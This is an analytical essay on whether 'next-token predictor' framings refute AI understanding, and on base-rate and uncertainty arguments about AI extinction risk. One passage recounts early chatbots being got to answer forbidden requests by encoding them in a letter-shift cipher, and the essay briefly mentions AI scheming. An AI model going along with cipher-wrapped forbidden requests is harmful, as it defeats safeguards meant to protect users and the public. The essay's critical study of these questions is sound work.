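One reply is that the description is out of date. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper answers Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic, who wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Piper points out that prediction is only the first stage of training. She asked a version of GPT-2 with no further training who was president in 1880. It continued the question as if it were the start of a sentence, inventing a president who resigned under fire. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by training it to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning to make accurate and satisfying answers more likely.

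A reader objected that the finished chatbot still produces a probability for each possible next token. On this view, the later stages only shift the probabilities, and nearly all of the model's information comes from the first stage. Hussain and colleagues agree that prediction took up the vast majority of the data and computing power, at least in 2025. Piper therefore seems to overstate her case when she credits later training with almost all of the models' intelligent behaviour. Her example, GPT-2, is also small and old, so it mixes the effects of later training and size. The larger GPT-3, for instance, could do simple sums without any later training.

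Piper also notes that a chatbot can write deliberately unpredictable text, which seems odd for a machine that only picks likely words. This is a weaker argument, because once a user asks for surprising text, surprising text is the likely continuation.

### Alexander's levels

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), Scott Alexander gives a reply that does not depend on the later training. He argues that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of explanation, and that humans are predictors on the same levels as AI.

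| Level | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution selects for survival and reproduction | Companies design models for profit |
| Learning rule | The brain predicts what its senses will report next | The model predicts the next token |
| Thoughts that result | Knowing that tigers pounce, or carrying the one in a sum | Probably a model of the world as well |
| Underlying mechanisms | Cells that track location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity | Helix-like curves that track position in a line of text |

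The genome has no room for everything a person needs to know, such as the vocabulary of their native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. Alexander thinks brains do this mainly by predicting the next piece of sensory input and adjusting their connections when they get it wrong. Someone who knows that tigers pounce can predict much better what a tiger will do next, so a brain that learns to predict also learns about tigers. AI companies also found it inefficient to write everything in by hand, so they gave their models a learning rule instead.

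Alexander says the mistake is to infer what a mechanism does from the process that shaped it. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but nobody solves a maths problem by wondering how to have sex with the number three. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy uses the same brain to renounce reproduction altogether. Hussain and colleagues give a scholarly version of this parody, in which humans are "just next-child producers":

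1. Evolution selected humans only for leaving descendants.
2. So humans are just machines for leaving descendants.
3. So humans do not really think.

Almost everyone rejects the conclusion, and the step from a simple objective to a simple system is the same as in the target argument. Alexander concedes that the match is not exact, since reproduction belongs to the outer process and token prediction to the learning rule. Hussain and colleagues mention other differences, for example that the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured aims that encourage thinking. A critic can use these differences, but the argument then depends on what token prediction in particular can produce and no longer follows from the simplicity of the objective.

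Critics could also reply that a language model outputs next-token probabilities every time it runs, whereas people do not reproduce every time they think. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes what the model does now as well as how it learned. This is true, but the form of an output reveals little about the process that produces it. A novelist at a keyboard chooses one key at a time, but she can still have a plot in mind.

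The parody refutes the universal claim that a system can do only what its training rewarded. A learning rule can still be evidence about the system it produces. Evolution helps to explain why people like sugar, and training on human text helps to explain why chatbots produce plausible falsehoods. Alexander accepts that each system's strengths and weaknesses depend partly on what it learned to predict. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point about levels more cautiously, saying that next-token training profoundly shapes a model's output but that we don't know whether the model functions that way. The same caution applies to anyone who is confident that models do think.

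### How Claude breaks a line

In *I Had A Dream* (2026), Aaronson recounts a dream in which another professor insists that a language model is a giant lookup table, sliced up and recombined to disguise what it is. Aaronson begins to answer that the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No table could hold an answer to each sequence, so a model has to compute its answers somehow.

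Alexander's example of such a computation comes from researchers at Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. People can see when they are running out of room on a line, but the model receives only a list of numbers that stand for tokens. The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model was predicting the breaks in the right places by the third line.

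1. It adds up the lengths of tokens to keep track of how many characters the current line contains and how wide the earlier lines were.
2. It compares the two numbers to estimate how many characters remain.
3. It compares the remaining space with the length of the word it plans to write next, and predicts a line break if the word will not fit.

Suppose the width is 50 and the line already has 42 characters. Eight remain, but an eight-letter word needs nine with the space before it, so the model should start a new line.

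The model stores these numbers along a curve that twists through six dimensions and looks like a helix in three of them. This uses far fewer dimensions than giving each of 150 possible counts its own, and it distinguishes the counts better than a single dimension would. To compare the count with the width, the model rotates one curve against another so that they match most strongly when the difference between the two numbers falls within a certain range. When the researchers altered the count in those six dimensions, the model changed where it broke the line. Erasing the dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. These results are good evidence that the model uses the curve.

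Alexander reports the main finding correctly. The model counts and compares, which is very different from looking up which tokens tend to follow which. He also says that the inside of an AI's thoughts doesn't look like next-token prediction, but here it partly does, since the mechanism includes a planned next word and components that Gurnee and colleagues label "predict newline". The study shows that predicting a token can involve real calculation, but not that the model is doing something other than predicting.

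Line breaking may also be an unusually tidy case. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they found such a clear mechanism because the model does the task so well, and even tiny models can learn it. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three other models. They found the curves when a model could work out the quantity from individual tokens, but got messier results on tasks that involved combining information across a text or extracting its meaning. We can't infer from line breaking that a model's answers about tigers come from the kind of knowledge a person has.

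### Do brains learn by predicting?

Alexander's claim that people are also predictors relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its input and correcting itself when it is wrong. He writes that neuroscientists increasingly treat it as a key principle of the brain, and calls it a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction. Antonello's 2026 eLife commentary, *Language Models*, describes it as one of the most prominent theories of how the brain learns, but considers the question open.

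Some of the most direct evidence came from people who listened to a story while researchers recorded their brain activity. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers that captures information about it. They could use a word's numbers to predict brain activity recorded well before the listener heard that word. It looked as if the brain had already worked out what was coming.

Inés Schönmann and three colleagues found another explanation. Neighbouring words carry information about each other. If the next word is "Liberty", the listener has probably just heard "Statue of". A statistical method given the next word can therefore partly estimate the brain's response to the current ones, even if the brain predicts nothing. Schönmann's team ran the same kind of analysis on systems that cannot predict anything, including a representation of the sound of the speech, and found the same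 supposed signs of prediction. Earlier attempts to correct for the links between words did not solve the problem.

Antonello calls this a reductio ad absurdum, and it is also a good example of an argument that proves too much, because the method would show that a sound recording anticipates what the speaker will say. There is other evidence, however, that people predict words. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), call prediction a core principle of human cognition and point out that people read predictable words faster and that their brains respond less to them. But people could predict words constantly without prediction being the main way their brains learn.

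Even if predictive coding is right, it may not make brains much like language models. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, write that the models' successes are "at best rhetorically connected" with the theory, because the models have limited biological plausibility. People find unlikely words harder to process, and a language model can describe this effect well, but the effect comes entirely from probabilities in the model and may have other causes in people. The models' probabilities also fail to capture some human patterns, such as how people handle sentences that swap who did something and whom it was done to. Nair and Phillips do find recent models of reading based on predictive coding promising, and report that one explains reading data about as well as language models of similar size.

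Language models' predictions are also diverging from people's. Early models explained human reading times better as they improved at predicting words. According to Oh and Linzen, this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022, because the models had become much better at prediction than people. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also retain earlier text almost perfectly. People stumble over the sentence "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, but models predict only mild difficulty.

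None of this weakens the point about levels. The parody about leaving descendants works even if the brain learns by a method nobody has thought of, since it needs only one case in which a simple objective produced a thinking system. But the claim that humans and AI are the same kind of predictor depends on a fairly strong version of predictive coding. The evidence so far does not establish that claim.

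A difference between brains and AI does not by itself show that AI cannot think. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris says that AI researchers are not re-creating human biology but "discovering new routes to intelligence". Aaronson imagines asking the professor from his dream what our own brains do at the lowest level, and how she knows that it is fundamentally different. He suspects she would say that it just has to be. Like the people who use Gödel's theorem against AI, she can avoid concluding that people do not think by holding that human thought is special, but she then needs evidence for this. Anyone who used Aaronson's question to argue that brains and language models work alike would also need evidence, because not knowing how brains work is no reason to think that they do.

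### Bodies, goals and the things words refer to

Critics can do better by naming a particular difference and explaining why thought or understanding depends on it. The most common suggestion is a body. Piper replies that if intelligence requires a body that can move around and explore the world, then Stephen Hawking was not intelligent. This refutes the claim that a thinker must be able to move, but not the claim that a mind must *develop* in a body, because Hawking learned to walk, talk and handle objects as a child, before he was paralysed.

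Action is a more promising difference. During the first stage of training, nothing the model predicts can change the text that comes next. A child who wonders whether a cup will fall can push it and find out, which separates causes from coincidences much better than watching does. Someone who can only watch may therefore understand less about causes, but can still understand a lot, as astronomers do about stars. The difference has also shrunk, because a model that writes and runs programs during reinforcement learning learns from the results of its own actions, though only inside a computer.

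One reader of Aaronson's post says that language models have no real needs or desires, and no continuity of experience. This may matter a great deal for whether AI has feelings or would ever want power, but it is harder to see why following a proof would require needs or desires. Another reader, Joshua Zelinsky, offers a more useful test. People got some early chatbots to answer forbidden requests by writing them in a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on. A person who found a request repugnant would not agree to it just because it was in code. Zelinsky infers that the models lacked some of the ways people form goals and model the world, but allows that more training might fix this.

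The difference that bears most directly on understanding is grounding, or contact with the things that words refer to. Alexander's person learns about tigers from seeing and hearing them, while a model trained only on text learns from how the word "tiger" appears among other words. Bender and Koller's octopus argument relies on this difference. The point about levels does not answer their argument, because a mechanism could do much more than predict tokens and still have no connection with tigers. Because Bender and Koller specify what the models lack, Hussain and colleagues exempt them from their criticism.

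People also understand many words without direct contact with what the words refer to. Someone blind from birth can learn a good deal about colours from conversation, and people understand the word "dinosaur" without having seen one. Bender and Koller's defenders can answer that such people connect the new words to others they learned through their senses, whereas a model trained on text has no such words to start from. The line-break study suggests that the model may have a very small starting point, because it computes the length of a line, a fact about the text itself that its input never states. Knowing the length of a line is still far from knowing what a tiger is.

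However, grounding does not depend on whether a system predicts tokens. Developers also train models on images and sound, which they can convert into tokens. A model that predicts what a video of a tiger will show next is still a next-token predictor, but its tokens come from light that bounced off a tiger. If the critics are right about grounding, the source of a model's tokens is what matters, and calling the model "just a next-token predictor" draws attention to the wrong thing.

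## "It has always turned out fine": arguments from past alarms, limits and uncertainty

Some people expect AI to become very capable and still see no cause for alarm, because earlier warnings about new technology did not come true. *The Doomers Were Right*, by the blogger algon33, gives a common version of this argument. The reasoning is that people once said television would destroy reading and coffee shops would destroy the social order, yet the world has thrived, so we should be wary of anyone who cries "halt" at the latest invention. LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee.

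On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander parodied the coffee comparison as the argument that someone once wrongly thought halibut were not fish, so AI is also a kind of fish. The parody is fair against anyone who infers from a single mistaken worry that AI is safe, but people who mention coffee may mean it as a reminder of many mistaken worries. Alexander replies that people also worried too little about many dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, and that nobody has shown which kind of mistake is more common. He then noticed that he had once admired an argument with the same defect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, had pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. A single failed prediction of impossibility is little better as evidence about AI than a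 single mistaken worry about coffee.

### Twenty false alarms

A long record of false alarms is better evidence than one story. Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky used against Chollet's argument from the no free lunch theorem, gives a rough idea of how much better. Suppose people have warned 20 times that a technology would destroy civilisation, and were wrong every time. The rule gives the next warning this probability of being true:

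(0 + 1)/(0 + 20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5%

A 1-in-22 chance is not reassuring if the harm is human extinction, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to more than 360 million expected deaths. The risk also accumulates if a society ignores every warning. By the same rule, the chance that the next 20 warnings are all false is 21/41, so there is a 49% chance that at least one of them is true.

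However, the 4.5% depends largely on the rule's starting assumptions. As MIRI explains, the rule treats each case as a toss of the same coin and assumes at the start that every possible bias is equally likely. It therefore gives the first alarm a 50% chance of being true, which an optimist has no reason to accept. Someone who starts at 1%, and holds that view as firmly as if it came from a hundred earlier cases, ends up at 1 in 120, or 0.8%, after the same 20 alarms. The alarms don't show which starting assumptions are right.

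The assumption that the odds never change can matter even more. People who warn about AI risk point out that everyone who has died had a perfect record of survival until then. The table applies Laplace's rule to that record, counting each day a man has lived as one survival.

| Age | Chance of dying tomorrow, by the rule | Rough actual chance for an American man |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
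| 90 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The rule greatly underestimates the younger man's chance of survival and greatly overestimates the older man's, because its estimate rises with every day a man survives, even as his body wears out. A record of survival therefore has some value as evidence, but it misleads people when the danger is growing.

Alexander gives a similar example in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A doctor advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, so the patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had only said that the next dose might kill. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake when they say that AI safety advocates can be ignored about models trained with 10²⁵ operations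 because they also worried about 10²³ and 10²⁴.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that this assumes what is in dispute. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but optimists deny that AI must become catastrophic at some level of ability. If they might be right, each safe step is some evidence for them, and another reader's example shows that its strength depends on how many steps remain. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, and you think each day equally likely. One quiet day hardly changes your confidence, but after 990 quiet days it has fallen to about 50%. Nobody knows how far along the scale of ability AI is.

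The more confident someone was when they raised a false alarm, the more it should discredit them. If one person says there is no danger, another says there is a 2% danger each time, and we initially consider both views equally likely, the second view still has a probability of 48.5% after three uneventful occasions. If the second person had said 90% each time, the probability of their view would fall to 0.1%. The most confident risk proponents have mostly predicted what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence, and nobody has tested that prediction yet.

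### Which past cases count?

The rule also requires a list of comparable cases, and the choice of list can greatly change the answer. Alexander suggests the second and third lists below. The 20 alarms are only an illustration.

| Comparison class | Record | The rule's estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that a technology would destroy civilisation | 0 of 20 came true | 4.5% |
| Major inventions since farming began | 0 of 100 killed everyone | 1% |
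| Species that gave rise to a more intelligent successor | 12 of 12 died out | 93% |

Alexander doesn't believe the last figure. He offers it to show that anyone who argues from base rates has to explain why one list is better than another, and he compares the exchange of rival lists to a game of tennis. His list of species is also dubious. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of Africa for several hundred thousand years, and nobody knows whether one killed off the other.

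Even within one list, it can be hard to say which alarms were false. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), describes a series of failed prophecies beginning after the First World War. In one, Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Civilisation survived, but the war killed about 7% of Europeans, and a warning that bombers would devastate cities would have been correct. Landau-Taylor also mentions pollution and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. Industry solved these problems largely because governments required it to.

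A warning that people acted on is not a false alarm. If people acted on five of the 20 warnings, leaving those five out raises the estimate from 4.5% to 5.9% (1 in 17). If all five disasters would have happened without the warnings, the chance of disaster if people ignore the next warning is 27% (6 in 22).

The economist Bryan Caplan asked people who fear one disaster why that nightmare is so much more compelling than the ones they dismiss. In *So Far*, he printed a response from Yudkowsky, who lists the premises of the case for AI risk and asks which of them Caplan denies. One premise is that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. This is the right kind of answer because it identifies features that could make AI different from overpopulation or coffee. But it returns the debate to the arguments about AI that the historical record was supposed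 to let people avoid.

### Records that only survivors can read

Only survivors can consult a record of not going extinct, which further weakens it as evidence. If a thousand civilisations each develop 20 technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone in its civilisation, about 120 of the civilisations survive. Their historians all report 20 false alarms, as do the historians of a thousand other civilisations whose technologies were harmless. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* describes the general principle that observers should not be surprised to find that an event happened if there could be no observers without it.

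This weakens the optimists' evidence but may not eliminate it. If you are equally likely to be any of the surviving historians in this example, your chance of living in a dangerous civilisation is only 120 in 1,120, or about 11%. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen who all miss. She could not have observed her own death, but she still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how far such reasoning applies to the survival of our species.

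The problem also doesn't affect most of the prophecies on Landau-Taylor's list. If the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s had happened, billions of people would have lived to record them. These failed prophecies count fully against predictions of mass death, but they are weaker evidence about extinction.

A list of disasters that never happened does not show how often people were relying on luck. Near misses can help show this because survivors can study them. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* adds that during the Manhattan Project the physicist Richard Feynman noticed that labs were storing too much uranium too close together. An accident there would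 not have ended the world, but only because a nuclear chain reaction does not use the atmosphere as fuel.

### Bad methods and good institutions

Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs its own evaluation, and he does not argue that AI must be safe because past prophets were wrong. He objects to the way the predictions arise. First, intellectuals describe a danger that is possible in principle. Then someone describes vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, which takes looser assumptions, and journalists and activists drop the caveats. People wait twenty or thirty years and lose interest. He sees the same leap from "possible" to "soon" in forecasts about AI. For example, in a long 2020 report on when AI would transform the world, Ajeya Cotra acknowledged assuming a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was simpler to analyse.

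This is a much better argument than the one about coffee, because it concerns how the present alarm came about. If Landau-Taylor is right that such alarms are as common when the danger is imaginary as when it is real, the alarm is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Similarly, if a smoke detector goes off at random, the owner can't learn from its noise whether the house is on fire. Landau-Taylor's argument lowers the estimate of the danger for someone who worries mainly because experts do. It has much less effect on someone who has examined the technical arguments and found them convincing.

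Optimists can also point out that institutions adapt. Wealthy countries spent heavily on scrubbers, treatment plants and lined landfills, and the smog cleared. A reader of Alexander's post about the doctor similarly expects that defenders who have practised against each generation of AI systems could stop a single system trained with ten times as much computing power. Another reader asked whether enough weaker defenders could stop a much stronger system, and doubted that rival countries and companies would all be on the same side. Practice probably does help if abilities grow in small steps and people can still fix each failure, as they could with smog. The fear about AI is that a failure could leave people unable to fix it.

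### The harmless supernova

Other optimistic arguments rely on facts about AI itself, such as its limits or its resemblance to earlier technologies. In *Harmless supernova fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2017) parodies them by applying the same reasoning to an exploding star. The first two columns below follow his list, and the third adds a comparable claim about AI.

| Variant | A supernova is harmless because… | AI is manageable because… |
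|---|---|---|
| Bounded | its energy is finite, so a flame-retardant suit will do | physics and computation limit what it can do |
| Continuous | no sharp line separates hot from "super" hot, so we need only better heat-resistant materials | it improves by degrees, so we need only better versions of present safeguards |
| Varying | some parts of the Earth will be further away and cooler | it is bad at some tasks |
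| Mundane | it can't burn through time itself | it isn't magic |
| Precedented | governments already control hydrogen bombs | people have controlled every earlier technology |
| Undefinable | nobody can say exactly when a shining sun becomes a supernova | nobody can define intelligence |

All six reasons are roughly true of a supernova, so none of them is enough to show that something is safe. According to *Harmless supernova*, the first fails because something can be finite and still harmful. The second fails because methods that work at low temperatures can fail at high ones, even with no sharp line between the two. The third fails because even the coolest place near a supernova is too hot to survive in.

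But a candle's energy is also finite and its heat also varies from place to place, and a candle is manageable. Safe and dangerous things share these features, so what matters is how large the danger is compared with our ability to handle it. We know the answer for a supernova, which releases about as much energy as the Sun will emit in its whole lifetime. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The parody refutes the inference from "limited" to "safe", but it gives no reason to think that AI is more like a supernova than a candle.

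Few people make the inference so crudely. The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *AI Will Save the World*, comes close when he writes that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology". This assumes that people will keep control, which is what risk proponents doubt. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, argues more carefully that AI is roughly a normal science like physics or biology and is dangerous in the way they are, "but perhaps more so". He concludes that we should reduce its risks much as we do theirs. The parody does little to undermine this general view, because he neither calls AI harmless nor relies on precedent alone. But to answer it, he has to say how much more dangerous AI could become before the methods that work for biology stopped working.

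### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee what AI will lead to, just as nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. He considers extinction one distant possibility among many, and says people who argue themselves into fearing it have accepted "an illusion of predictability". He concludes that we should go ahead with AI. The essay first appeared in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, and The Free Press later reprinted it.

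Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reduces this to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He parodies it with an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers see approaching the Earth. Nobody would conclude that the starship must be safe just because they have no idea what it will do.

He tries three ways of filling the gap in Cowen's argument:

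1. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so extinction is unlikely until someone proves otherwise. Alexander answers that there is no obvious base rate for alien starships or for superhuman AI.
2. There are many possible outcomes and extinction is only one. Alexander answers that anyone could lower the danger from the starship by thinking up more scenarios, such as aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread.
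3. We should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that early in 2020 doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

The second reply is correct, for the same reason that counting possible goals can't show how likely an AI is to scheme. But Alexander then makes a similar mistake when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will cure every disease and kill nobody" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a probability of 50%, because at most one of them can be true.

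Alexander's two steps also leave out much of the essay. Cowen expects great upheavals and does not say that everything will be fine. He supports alignment research and has funded some of it. His main reason for going ahead is that there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. If America holds back, he expects it to face the same uncertainty without the benefits of AI, and perhaps with China in the lead. The starship analogy does not address this argument about which risk to take, because nobody chose to build the starship or expects to gain from its arrival. As a parody of the whole essay, it therefore fails the test of using the premises that Cowen asserts. It does succeed against the passage in which he moves from "nobody can foresee this" to "a distant possibility".

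Cowen responded, and Alexander replied. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* notes that their dispute was partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original essay. Cowen knows the fallacy, because he warns against it when he writes about climate change. In a passage that the blog MasterResource quotes, he says that people who distrust climate models should worry more about extreme outcomes, and he adds, "do not assume that uncertainty is the friend of inaction". To be consistent, he needs a relevant difference between climate change and AI. He might say that cutting emissions is feasible while halting AI worldwide is not, but that is a claim about policy and does not reduce the risk from AI.

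Some caution about arguments like these is more defensible. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers doubt that abstract theory can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. Cowen makes a similar point when he mocks "a nine-part argument". If each of nine necessary steps has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being right. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* that the danger does not depend on one such chain. He thinks that once the most powerful intelligence is no longer human, most outcomes are bad, whichever details turn out to be wrong. If he is right, multiplying the steps of one scenario underestimates the risk. But "most outcomes are bad" is also an abstract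 claim about an unprecedented situation, so these researchers will want evidence for it too.

One of Mowshowitz's readers observes that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and extreme pessimists more optimistic. Such uncertainty is therefore as good an objection to someone who is 99% sure of safety as to someone who is 99% sure of doom.

### Does precaution prove too much?

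Optimists have their own parody of the argument that people should stop developing AI because it might be catastrophic. Cowen imagines someone objecting to fire: "Everything will burn! You can kill people with fire!" Baldwin said in the same speech that the only way to disarm completely was to abolish flying, and that it might have been better if people had never learned to fly. Nuclear power is a more painful example, because opposition to it kept some countries burning more coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity.

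If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to rule out an action, it rules out not building AI as well as building it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that a fleet of Vogons, the aliens who demolish the Earth in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might be on its way, and that rapid progress in AI might be our only hope. The commenter asked, "Are you willing to take that chance?" and wrote that there is no evidence that this is false.

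This refutes the universal rule that people must stop whatever might be catastrophic. Most people who warn about AI risk can reply that their rule is narrower and applies only when the chance of an irreversible disaster is too high. As *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains, the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War established how much risk society would accept, and governments have yet to agree on such thresholds for AI. A threshold need not prohibit much. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. No serious estimate for the printing press or the aeroplane would have come near that limit, but the 4.5% from the rule of succession is about 15,000 times higher.

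Exceeding a threshold need not lead to a permanent ban. The doctor in Alexander's story could have recommended a trial of the drug. Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, rejects both "Shut it all down" and "Just go for it", and proposes a crash programme of alignment research modelled on the rapid development of Covid vaccines. The parody about fire has more force against people who want to stop AI indefinitely, because they have to account for the medicines and other benefits people would lose.

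A threshold is of little use if people can't agree on the probability to compare with it. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and cited a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher would say 5 to 10%. Landau-Taylor considers such surveys worthless for predicting an event of this kind. But even if the surveys are worthless, someone who wants to go ahead under Compton's limit needs a reason to think that the true figure is thousands of times lower.
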